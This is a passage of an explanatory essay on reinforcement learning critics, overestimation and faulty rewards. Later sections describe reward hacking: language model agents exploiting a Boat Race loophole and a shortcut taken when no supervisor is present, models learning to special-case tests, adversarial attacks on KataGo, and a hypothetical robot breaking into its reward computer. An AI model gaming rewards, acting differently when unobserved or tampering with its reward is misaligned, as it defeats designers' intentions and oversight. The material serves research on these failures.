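The overestimate grows when such rooms are in a row. Suppose every lever opens the door to the next room and there is no reward anywhere, so the true value of every room is 0. In the last room, the highest estimate averages 1.54. In the room before it, each lever's estimate is 0.9 × 1.54, or 1.39, plus a fresh error of its own, so the highest estimate averages about 2.9. By the tenth room from the end it averages about 10, and in a very long row it approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.9), or 15.4.

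Thrun and Schwartz worked out how accurate a critic has to be to survive this. They took a path on which the only reward is 1, at the goal. The correct values shrink by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, so far from the goal neighbouring values hardly differ, and a small overestimate can make the state further away look better. For a path of $L$ steps, their condition for avoiding this is

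$$\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^{L} \ge \gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With 60 steps and 5 actions, no choice of γ satisfies the condition unless ε is below 0.00943, which is less than 1 per cent of the reward. This is a worst case, but the results were similar in the paper's simulations, where a robot that had to get past an obstacle to reach a goal failed to learn at all when γ was 0.98 or higher. With one type of network, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, even though no return could exceed 1.

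*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulates a roulette player who can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away, worth 0, is the best choice. After 100,000 updates of every action, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Every bet leads back to the same table, so the overestimate compounded with each update. Because the overestimates were almost equal, they would have been harmless if the player had only been choosing among bets. But walking away kept its correct value of 0, so it ranked last.

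Further experience eventually corrects such errors if the critic is a table. A slower decline in the learning rate brought the estimated value of the bets down to about 9.60 dollars in the same number of updates, which is still far too high for a losing bet.

### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

The trouble comes from using the same numbers to pick an action and to say how good it is. Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, trains two critics, A and B, on separate parts of the experience. To update A after a step, the algorithm looks up which next action A rates highest, then takes B's value for that action:

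$$\hat Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q_A(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, \hat Q_B(s',a^*) - \hat Q_A(s,a)\,\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \hat Q_A(s',a')$$

A coin toss decides which critic to update, and the two swap roles when it is B. In the lever room, A's highest rating still averages 1.54. But B's errors are independent of A's, so B's rating of the same lever averages 0, which is correct.

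When the actions differ in value, the two-critic method underestimates. Suppose two levers are worth 1 and 0, and the estimates again have standard normal errors. The higher of one critic's two estimates averages 1.20, so ordinary Q-learning is too high by 0.20. With two critics, A picks the worse lever 24 per cent of the time, and B then gives that lever a value of 0 on average. The combined estimate therefore averages 0.76, which is 0.24 too low.

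Van Hasselt and colleagues brought the idea to deep learning. They first measured the problem in the deep Q-network, or DQN, which had reached human level on many Atari video games. They compared its estimates with the returns it later received and found overestimates in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates grew enormous. In Pong, however, DQN played optimally even though its estimates were slightly too high.

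DQN already kept an older copy of its network to stabilise training. Double DQN chose actions with the current network and scored them with that copy. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100, the median score over 49 Atari games rose from 93.5 with DQN to 114.7 with Double DQN.

But an older copy of a network shares most of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated in all but Montezuma's Revenge. Their algorithm trains two critics on each other's estimates, as the 2010 method did, but lets them share most of a network. Compared with Double DQN, it reduced the overestimate in 42 games, scored higher in 47, and raised the overall score by 31 per cent.

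Splitting the critics further, into two entirely separate networks, shrank the overestimates so much that they often became underestimates, but the gain over Double DQN was only 23 per cent. Giving those networks separate stores of experience lowered the estimates again and substantially harmed performance. Among current algorithms of this kind, the one with the least overestimation therefore does not play best, because the changes that make critics independent also stop them from sharing what they learn.

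### Taking the lower of two estimates

A robot arm's motors have too many possible settings to compare them all, so designers usually train an actor to find actions the critic rates highly. Training uses the critic's slope to adjust the actor's choices in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that, under some simple assumptions, this training also produces overestimates. The paper confirms this on simulated walking robots by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 runs.

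Double DQN's trick was no help here, because an actor changes so slowly that the older copy is nearly identical to the current network. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target for both:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\left(\hat Q_1(s',a'),\, \hat Q_2(s',a')\right)$$

This target is never higher than the one that the critic guiding the actor would have used alone. In the lever room, the lower of the two ratings averages about −0.05 for the lever that one critic rates highest, and −0.56 for a lever picked without looking at either critic. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this downward bias because underestimates spread less than overestimates. The actor picks overrated actions, and their inflated values then enter the targets for earlier states, whereas it avoids underrated actions, so those errors mostly don't spread.

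TD3 also adds a little random noise to the action $a'$ before scoring it. Without this noise, the actor can settle on a narrow peak in the critic's estimate, where one precise action has a high value and nearby actions don't. Such a peak is more likely to be an error than a real difference in value, and the noise flattens it by averaging over nearby actions.

The effect of the minimum varied by robot. Removing it from the full algorithm cut the average return from 4,185 to 850 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 4,565 to 2,579 on a two-legged walker. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the return rose slightly without it, from 9,533 to 9,793.

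### Learning from a fixed dataset

A system that learns only from recorded data cannot try an overrated action and find out that it disappoints. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by training the critic to give lower values to actions it rates highly unless they appear in the data. In its most common form, their method adds a penalty to the usual loss for each recorded state:

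$$\beta\left[\,\log \sum_{a} e^{\hat Q(s,a)} - \hat Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\right]$$

The sum of exponentials depends mostly on the highest estimates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the data include a robot cleaning in a certain state, and the critic's estimates there are 7 for cleaning and 9 for an action that nobody has tried in that state. The untried action contributes 88 per cent of the sum. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers that action's estimate with a force of 0.88β and raises the estimate for cleaning with equal force. The ordinary loss soon stops the estimate for cleaning from rising, because the data contain a target for it. Nothing in the data directly counters the fall in the untried action's estimate, so it continues until the action's share of the sum is negligible.

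Kumar and colleagues proved that if β is large enough, the critic's average estimate for the policy it is evaluating is no higher than that policy's real value. The critic may still overrate individual actions that are common in the data. On all three tasks where they checked, the estimates were below the returns. The project page, *Conservative Q-Learning*, reports that earlier methods tended to overestimate, including some that took the lowest estimate from a group of critics. Conservative Q-learning also performed better in one medium-sized maze that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, scoring 61.2 while all five rival methods scored 0.

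### An error that two critics share

All these remedies measure a critic's error against the reward function. They bring the estimate closer to the reward value or push it below that value, and none of their formulas includes the designers' intention.

Maximisation exploits any difference between the critic's estimates and the designers' intentions, including the reward gap. If the ten levers were instead ten plans that the designers consider worthless, and the reward function scored them with standard normal errors, a critic that predicted reward perfectly would rate its top plan at 1.54 on average. Double Q-learning couldn't detect the problem, because a second perfect critic would give that plan the same rating, so taking the lower of the two would change nothing. A second critic helps only with errors that the first doesn't share, and both share the reward function's errors because they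 learn from it.

With enough experience of covered cameras, double Q-learning would remove the underestimate that kept the robot cleaning instead of covering its camera. Conservative Q-learning might keep the estimate low, but only if covered cameras were rare in the data.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

A Go program's reward function rewards winning, which is what its designers want, so any harm comes from what the program has learned. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, using a search guided by a neural network that evaluates positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97 per cent of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings.

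The opponents were not good at Go, but they led KataGo into positions that it misjudged, and it then blundered. In the most effective attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the opponent's, and KataGo does not evaluate the ring as being in danger until it is too late. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

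Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. Two years later, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a different repair. All the earlier victims had used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small patches, so the researchers trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached professional strength and won two of three games against professionals.

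The original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against this new program, even when the program searched just 512 positions per move. But after the researchers trained the attacker further against the new program, the attacker won 78 per cent of games, even though the program now searched 65,536 positions per move. The new program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11. The researchers concluded that the weakness comes from the way such programs train, or from deep learning more generally.

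Both programs were excellent against ordinary opponents, who seldom create these rings, so an average over normal games would have shown almost nothing wrong. The 2.5 per cent result shows that a repair can look much better than it is if it is tested only against old attacks. Letting the program search for longer gave little protection, because it scored possible future positions with the same faulty network.

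### Turner's argument about evaluators

In Go, an opponent searched for the errors. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that many proposed AI systems would conduct the same search against themselves. In these designs, an actor proposes plans, an evaluator rates them, and the actor's only aim is to find plans with high ratings. If the designers want diamonds, the evaluator might estimate how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some possible plans would probably get a huge rating but produce no diamonds, and a capable actor has a strong incentive to find them.

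Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the son cares about working hard, while another cares only about what his mental model of his mother would rate as hard work. At first they behave alike. Then the second boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans involving the gym teacher get slightly better ratings, so he spends more time near the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that his model of her rates at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first boy could find the scribbles too, but he would have no reason to draw them, because they don't involve any work.

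Turner's argument applies to systems that search an enormous range of plans for the highest rating, not to everyone who compares plans. A person who picks whichever of three research projects feels best may choose badly because of a passing mood, but the mistake will probably be small. The argument also does not concern breaking into the evaluator's hardware, since the boy's model of his mother is in his own head. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator able to withstand an actor of comparable intelligence, and he recommends designs that never have to rate every plan an AI could think of.

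Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that this considers only one side. An intelligent system puts strong selection pressure on whatever guides it. A system guided by an evaluator may fool it, while one guided by values it acquired in training may have values slightly different from those its designers wanted, and the same pressure will expose the difference. Suppose the second boy thinks hard work means spending hours at his desk. He doesn't want to fool anyone, and his idea works well enough when he is choosing between homework and television. But if he could rearrange his whole life, he might sit at his desk all day and learn nothing.

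Another participant suggested that an evaluator must still be worse because it adds a second discrepancy, since the evaluation of the designers' goals may be wrong as well as the goals themselves. Shah answered that the sizes of the discrepancies matter more than their number. An AI that seeks a person's approval also doesn't need a full statement of that person's values in advance. He thought that instilling the right values would take most of the same tools as building a good evaluator, so the evaluator would add almost no difficulty.

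Turner replied that the two kinds of system tolerate different amounts of error. Values have to be fairly good, but an evaluator has to be good on every plan the actor can find, because one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the outcome. He conceded that a system acting on its values can also be fooled. In a commenter's example, the hard-working boy reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. Turner said the boy could make such a mistake, but would not be looking for it and would want to avoid it.

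The distinction between stumbling on an error and searching for it still holds. The Go results show that a program can be superhuman in ordinary play and still lose most of its games to an opponent that looks for its mistakes. They also count against Shah's estimate that an evaluator adds almost no difficulty, because an evaluator kept its blind spot even when it had a perfect objective to learn from. But Shah is right that removing the evaluator does not correct values that differ from the intended ones.

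The distinction also offers less protection than it seems to if training itself searches for highly rated actions. TD3's actor has no desire for high ratings, but in each of the original training runs the algorithm adjusted it about half a million times towards actions that the critic rated higher. Those adjustments can lead the actor to actions that the critic overrates.

### Why search turns up the harmful errors

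Overrating the chosen plan is not harmful in itself. Suppose a system considers 1,000 plans whose intended values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its critic's errors have the same distribution. The top-rated plan will have an average rating of 4.58 and an average intended value of half that, 2.29. Despite the overestimate, this plan is far better than one picked at random, and searching more plans would generally find an even better one. Turner's conclusion therefore requires occasional enormous errors in addition to maximisation bias.

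Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the critic, so that it is rated 45 when its intended value is −5. A system that picks plans at random will carry out such a plan once in 1,000 choices on average. With the same critic, a system that picks the highest-rated of 10 plans will do so about 1 per cent of the time. If it picks from 1,000 plans, the figure rises to 63 per cent, and if it picks from 10,000, it is almost certain to choose a plan that exploits the flaw.

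Searching over more plans also makes a critic's protective underestimates less reliable, because the system needs to find only one version of a bad plan that the critic rates too highly. The camera robot was safe because its critic rated covering the camera 1 and cleaning 7. But a capable planner could cover the lens with a cloth, tape or a coffee cup, or turn the camera to the wall. Suppose the critic's ratings for such variants average 1, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3. A single variant then has a 2 per cent chance of being rated above cleaning. The chance that at least one is rated above cleaning rises to 21 per cent among 10 variants and 90 per cent among 100.

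## When an inaccurate critic protects against a faulty reward

Nobody had planned the low value estimate that kept the robot from covering its camera. Such estimates arise easily because a critic learns mainly about what the system actually does.

Suppose a robot in a parcel depot earns a point whenever its scanner reads a label. The designers want parcels in the right bins. An hour of sorting earns about 30 points, while an hour of scanning the same parcel repeatedly would earn 60 and sort nothing. Because the robot never did this in training, the critic's estimate for rescanning is still 5, roughly what it was before training. The estimate for sorting has risen to 30, so the robot sorts parcels.

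The mistake also tends to last, because the robot avoids actions the critic underrates and so gets no returns that would raise the estimate. When the critic overrates an action, the robot tries it and gets a lower return than predicted. More training therefore makes the critic more accurate about sorting but may leave its error about rescanning unchanged.

### What keeps a loophole hidden

The loophole has to be rare in the data for this protection to last. If each accidental hour of rescanning moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 60, the first accident raises it from 5 to 10.5 and the sixth takes it past 30, after which the robot rescans on purpose.

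The protection also depends on exploration not finding the loophole. If random exploration produces an hour of rescanning once every 10,000 hours on average, the chance of at least one such hour is about 10 per cent in 1,000 hours of training and more than 99 per cent in 50,000.

The critic must also not extrapolate in favor of the exploit. A critic that has learned to expect a point for every beep of the scanner could value rescanning at nearly 60 before the robot ever tries it. Byrnes observes that capable systems constantly judge new plans by their familiar parts, as this critic would. Starting values matter too, because in a task where every step loses a point, familiar actions have negative values and an untried action with an estimate near 0 looks like the best one available.

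All this assumes that the critic's estimates determine what the robot does. A critic that serves only as a baseline gives no such protection.

### Pessimism on purpose

Designers can choose how a critic treats the unknown. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), systems that learn by acting usually get inflated estimates where data are thin, so that they go and collect more. In offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data, a system can't do that, so designers often use pessimism, which lowers the estimates instead. One such algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, computes

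$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,[\hat V(s')] - \Gamma(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ and the average over next states come from the data, and the penalty Γ (capital gamma) grows with the uncertainty about that action.

Suppose the depot's penalty is 60 divided by the square root of the number of recorded hours. With 400 hours, sorting gets 30 − 3 = 27. With one hour, rescanning gets 60 − 60 = 0. Rescanning gets 25.4 with three hours, which is still below sorting, but with four it gets 30 and overtakes sorting. Pessimism therefore protects against a loophole only while the data contain very few examples of it.

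*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism guarantees the system can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee concerns reward, so it applies equally to a policy of rescanning. If the recordings cover that policy well, pessimistic training will find a policy that earns about as much reward or more.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

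In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) give striking evidence that pessimism can make up for a bad reward function. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained about 16,000 agents with five ordinary offline algorithms, none of which could detect that the rewards were wrong.

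One task uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without falling, and another uses a two-legged walker. The table gives the average number of steps before the robot fell, out of 1,000, for agents trained on medium-quality recordings. ATAC is a pessimistic actor-critic algorithm, and CQL is conservative Q-learning. In the recordings, Hopper lasted 457 steps on average and the walker lasted 840.

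| Reward in training | Hopper, ATAC | Walker, ATAC | Walker, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 808 | 977 | 991 |
| True, falls deleted | 840 | 990 | 130 |
| Zero | 1,000 | 1,000 | 105 |
| Random | 999 | 998 | 87 |
| Inverted | 998 | 1,000 | 322 |

With ATAC, robots that learned from an inverted reward stayed up longer than robots that learned from the true one. They also generally scored well on the true reward, which counts forward movement. Imitation can't explain this, because an agent trained just to copy the Hopper recordings lasted only 541 steps.

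When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they also deleted the moments at which the robot fell. In the second row, which uses the true reward, this deletion made little difference to ATAC but was enough on its own to make CQL fail on the walker. CQL's failure there is therefore weak evidence about the effect of wrong rewards.

### Why staying inside the data was enough

Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem with a constraint that nobody wrote down:

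$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde R}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le 0$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong, and $c$ is a cost of 1 for any state-action pair missing from the data. The system maximises this reward, but only among policies that stay within the data for as long as they run. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct.

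One example is a grid that contains a key and some lava. The true reward is 1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. The recording stops when the agent touches lava or when a time limit is reached, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely.

Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1 but are inverted, and the algorithm assigns the worst possible value, −10, to whatever comes after a recording stops. Touching the lava gives a reward of 1 and ends the recording, so its value is 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. Wandering for 20 steps until the time limit is worth about −1.2, because the −10 is discounted over 20 steps. Touching the key gives a reward of −1, but nothing unknown follows, so its value is −1. The agent therefore goes to the key, even though the reward function penalises doing so. In the experiment, all three wrong rewards produced the same successful policy,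 while an agent that imitated the data failed.

The other ingredient is what Li and colleagues call a positive bias in the data: policies that stay within the recorded behavior happen to perform well. In the Hopper data, the longest recordings mostly have the highest scores, because a fall ends the recording. Recordings of an expert also have this bias, because a policy can stay within them only by behaving like the expert.

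Researchers can estimate this bias by deliberately training on three wrong rewards. If $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J$ is the lowest true return that results from the wrong rewards, the estimate is $J^*/(J^*-J)$. With a $J^*$ of 100 and a $J$ of 80, the estimate is 5, and it becomes infinite when the wrong rewards do no damage. Li and colleagues also recommend such tests for benchmarks, since an algorithm might otherwise get credit for maximising a reward it hardly needed.

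### Where the effect disappeared

In the recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, every episode lasts 1,000 steps whether the robot runs well or badly. An agent that stays within the recorded behaviour therefore need not run fast, unless the recordings come from an expert. In most cases, agents trained with wrong rewards performed at best about as well as the recorded behaviour. On a dataset that mixed poor and excellent runs, they performed worse the further the reward was from the true one.

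Agents with wrong rewards also generally did worse than agents with the true reward on the Hopper and walker recordings that came from many different policies. This variety gave the agents many ways to stay within the data, not all of them good.

The way settings were chosen also somewhat helped the agents trained on wrong rewards. For each dataset and reward, the researchers tried up to four settings, mostly degrees of pessimism, and kept the one whose agent performed best under the true reward. The true reward therefore helped determine how pessimistic these agents were, even though it wasn't used to train them. A designer who has only a faulty reward function would have to choose the setting some other way.

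### The intention in the recordings

These agents had some information about the desired behaviour because the people who recorded their data stopped when a robot fell. In 15 tasks with a robot arm, Li and colleagues made the simulator end an episode as soon as the arm succeeded. Two of the pessimistic algorithms, trained with wrong rewards, then generally matched or beat imitation. Without the early ending, every episode would have lasted 500 steps, whether or not the arm succeeded, and the data would generally have had no positive bias.

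Designers can convey their intentions through the choice of data as well as through the reward function. On a benchmark for safe control, researchers deleted every recorded step that had a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. This worked about as well as the best specialised safety algorithms, except on tasks that involved circling, where the agents still incurred high safety costs. Deletion is attractive in fields such as medicine, where collecting examples of harm is itself harmful.

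This second route can also convey the wrong message. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favour behaviour the user doesn't want, even a correct reward may not fix it, and that relabelling the rewards won't easily remove a social prejudice from the recordings. At the depot, recordings of honest human sorters contain no rescanning, but recordings of an earlier robot might, and whoever filters them has to recognise rescanning to remove it.

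How much variety to collect then depends on how far the designers trust their reward function. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studies job scheduling with a reward that measures exactly what the designers want, an early finish. Recordings of random schedules helped because they showed the outcomes of many alternatives that a pessimistic system would otherwise undervalue for being absent from its data. When the researchers broke the link between reward and objective, the advantage of random data shrank or reversed. With a doubtful reward, narrow data from careful people is safer, although the system then misses good actions that none of those people tried.

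### Stopping before the intended value falls

A system can also avoid a loophole because training ends early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this in small simulated worlds in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They solved for the values almost exactly, so critic error played practically no part. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Here, it means that as the system pursues a faulty reward, the intended value first rises and then falls.

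They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Each policy is then a point, and all possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return increases as its point moves in that direction. If the faulty and intended rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the faulty reward's direction initially raises the intended return too. But the point eventually reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which may lower the intended return.

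Suppose the parcel robot starts by dividing its time equally between sorting, rescanning and idling. A new version of the reward gives 4 points for sorting, 5 for rescanning and 0 for idling, but the designers care only about sorting. The steepest way to increase the reward is to take time from idling and give twice as much of it to rescanning as to sorting. Sorting rises from 33 to 44 per cent of the robot's time before no idle time is left. After that, the robot can earn more only by replacing sorting with rescanning, so sorting falls to zero.

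The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an upper limit θ (theta) on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop once the reward gained per unit of distance falls below

$$\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the faulty reward's arrow, counting only the part of it that lies in directions the policy can move. For the parcel robot that length is 3.74 and the angle is about 71 degrees, so the threshold is 3.54. The first stretch gains 3.74 per unit and the second would gain only 0.71. The rule stops the robot at the corner, with 44 per cent of its time on sorting.

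If the points are swapped, so that sorting earns 5 and rescanning 4, the angle shrinks to 49 degrees and the threshold to 2.83. The robot reaches the corner with 56 per cent of its time on sorting, and further training would raise that to 100 per cent. But the second stretch still gains only 0.71 per unit, so the rule again stops training at the corner. The rule must avoid harm under every intended reward within the angle, and the second stretch would do harm under some of them.

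The intended value peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 trials in grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the kind of world. It also needs a correct limit on the angle, because if the designers underestimate the angle, the result in the worst case is as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, so the rule would still depend on information about what the designers intended.

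### Penalties for leaving the base model

Developers of language models usually limit behaviour in a different way. They start from a base model, already trained on text, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from the base model's. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With penalty strength λ (a different λ from the one in GAE), the best possible policy gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

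$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the base model cheats on a task in 0.1 per cent of its answers, and the reward function mistakenly scores cheating answers 1 point higher than honest ones. With λ at 1, the best policy cheats 0.27 per cent of the time. With the same faulty reward, it cheats 13 per cent of the time when λ is 0.2 and 96 per cent when λ is 0.1.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues derived the general form of this result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). They compared a model trained on the ideal reward with one trained on a faulty reward, and found that the loss depends on the exponential of the reward's error divided by λ. The loss can therefore grow very quickly as the error increases or the penalty weakens. They add that reward models are commonly trained on choices between pairs of answers, which show which answer people prefer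 but not by how much. The error can therefore be large even if the model predicts every choice correctly.

Averaging several reward models reduces the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that if each model is right on average and the models' errors are independent, the results approach those of the ideal reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. If one model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average of four has 0.5 and the average of 100 has 0.1. But if every model scores cheating one point too high because human raters failed to notice it, the average of 100 models is also one point too high. The proof assumes there are no such systematic errors, and the paper leaves them to future work.

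The penalty works best against behaviour that the base model rarely shows. Raising cheating from 0.1 to 96 per cent of answers takes a KL divergence of about 6.4, whereas raising flattery from 20 to 100 per cent takes only 1.6. This is consistent with *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which observes that severe over-optimisation occurs even under strict KL limits, because a model can exploit a feature such as a sycophantic tone while changing little overall.

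None of these calculations involves a critic. The penalty and the stopping rule restrain a system even when its value estimates are perfect, whereas a critic's error about an unvisited loophole restrains it only until the critic learns the loophole's value. The earlier test for harmful errors distinguishes these cases. If correcting the critic would make the behaviour worse, its error was protecting against the faulty reward. Offline pessimism falls somewhere in between, since it lowers the critic's estimates to keep the system close to the recorded behaviour. Replacing those estimates with accurate ones would remove that restraint.

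### Agents that find the loophole at once

A system that starts with a lot of knowledge may not need luck to find a loophole. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid puzzles, designed years earlier to study safety, into text for language models. In some puzzles, the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the researchers actually want. The prompts gave the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards.

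In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps of the track. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the puzzle, began stepping back and forth over a single arrow after 36 steps. It noted in its written reasoning that it had been oscillating, but carried on. In another puzzle, a shortcut leads to punishment only if a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward there and 13.4 on the hidden one.

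Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both scores, with no such gap. In Boat Race, the two larger models finished training with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Assigning credit more finely to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, giving them a longer memory and adding a bonus for randomness did not solve the problem.

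The training used GRPO, which has no critic, so the experiment doesn't test what a critic's low estimate would have done. It does show that a loophole can be the first behaviour a system tries. The models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never tried a full lap. A larger model that completed laps without training earned a visible reward of 24, so the intended behaviour would have earned about as much reward as the trick, but the trained models never discovered this.

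One of the good results also came from ignorance. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, a Qwen3 model got a high hidden score of 41 because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked into it. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. A model that correctly identified the tile might behave differently.

### Training only on honest answers

A model can still learn a tendency to cheat when every successful cheat is kept out of its training. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems that each came with one incorrect test. An honest program fails that test, because the only way to pass is to treat the test's input as a special case.

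The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and checked many by hand. Then they trained the model on these solutions with the instruction to cheat removed from the prompt, and it cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction in the prompt during training, it cheated less, as one would expect.

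This probably happened because the reasoning that came with the solutions taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them. Alex Turner, who suggested that perfect labels might still go wrong, takes the result as support for his view that training reinforces both an answer and the thinking that led to it. A commenter objected that the experiment shows this only for written reasoning, and that the computation inside the network could behave differently.

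The same data raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. Even so, every model cheated more than it did after ordinary training. The researchers tested only this kind of programming problem and a multiple-choice version, and they are almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models cheat today. The models also learned by imitating selected answers, with no critic involved. The result is still relevant to unvisited loopholes, because the training data contained no successful cheats to copy.

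### How long ignorance lasts

A critic's ignorance of a loophole is most dependable as protection when designers control the data and the system stops learning before deployment. A parcel robot trained on recordings of careful workers, with strong pessimism and no further updates, is unlikely to start rescanning parcels. Even then, the designers need to know that the recordings contain no rescanning, and if they know to look for it, they could often correct the reward function instead. The protection therefore matters most for loopholes they haven't thought of, which they also can't filter out of the data.

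An inaccurate critic's protection wears off quickly in a system that keeps learning. If a robot accidentally spends one hour in 10,000 rescanning, a single robot would probably run for months before its first such hour. A thousand robots that work round the clock and pool their experience would have a 91 per cent chance of producing one on the first day.

A system that reasons better doesn't need to discover a trick by accident. If it can read the scoring program, or has read about similar tricks, it can predict the reward for rescanning without trying it. According to the survey by Wang, Tian and their co-authors, shortcuts that a model learns on one task can also carry over to others, so a system may be drawn to a loophole after encountering only similar ones. Penalties for diverging from the base model hold up better against such predictions because they don't rely on the system being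 wrong about the reward. But they also weaken when the base model is capable enough to produce the trick often.

It is therefore best to assume that a capable system that explores will eventually exploit a loophole it has not yet visited. Designers can use the delay to find the fault in the reward function, or they can try to prolong the delay by halting the critic's updates.

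## Whether a critic should keep learning from a faulty reward

Halting a critic's updates would preserve its helpful mistakes, but it would preserve the harmful ones too. The choice is hardest when a system can tamper with its own reward signal, which AI researchers call wireheading. (The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever, sometimes until they collapsed, to send current through a wire in their own brains.)

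Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends sorting parcels. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, sorting forever is worth 10. The robot could instead spend five steps, earning nothing, breaking into the computer that stores its reward, and then set the reward to 1,000 per step. If the reward is whatever number the computer stores, breaking in is worth 0.9⁵ × 10,000, or about 5,905.

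*The technical alignment problem* calls the result a Catch-22. If the critic predicts reward perfectly, it rates breaking in at 5,905, so the robot breaks in. If the critic rates breaking in below 10, the robot keeps sorting, but the estimate is wrong by nearly 6,000 points, which makes the critic inner-misaligned by definition. By Byrnes's test for updates, raising the estimate for breaking in is bad because it moves the critic away from the designers' intention. Designers can use this test to identify which update to block, but it doesn't show them how to block it while allowing useful updates.

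### When a system would tamper with its reward

The robot breaks in only if the number that guides its choices reflects what tampering would bring, and knowing the facts about reward is not enough to ensure that. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the idea of taking it. In his model of the brain, the part that assigns value learns from rewards a person has felt and hardly at all from hearsay.

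His essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes such a system as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The agent understands the world and makes plans. The demon stands for temporal-difference learning. Without understanding anything, it compares how much the agent desired something with the reward that followed, then adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. The agent pursues its current desires, which may or may not include a desire for reward.

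The demon could attach value to the reward signal itself, but other concepts often acquire the value first. Suppose sweets always bring a reward of 5, and the critic has learned to value them at 5. Later the system forms a concept of its own reward signal, which is active whenever it eats sweets. The critic's total is already 5, so the error is zero and the new concept gains no value. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". Credit may also go mainly to whatever came slightly before the reward. He expects the usual outcome to be a weak drive to wirehead, like most people's wish to feel good, which competes with other things they care about.

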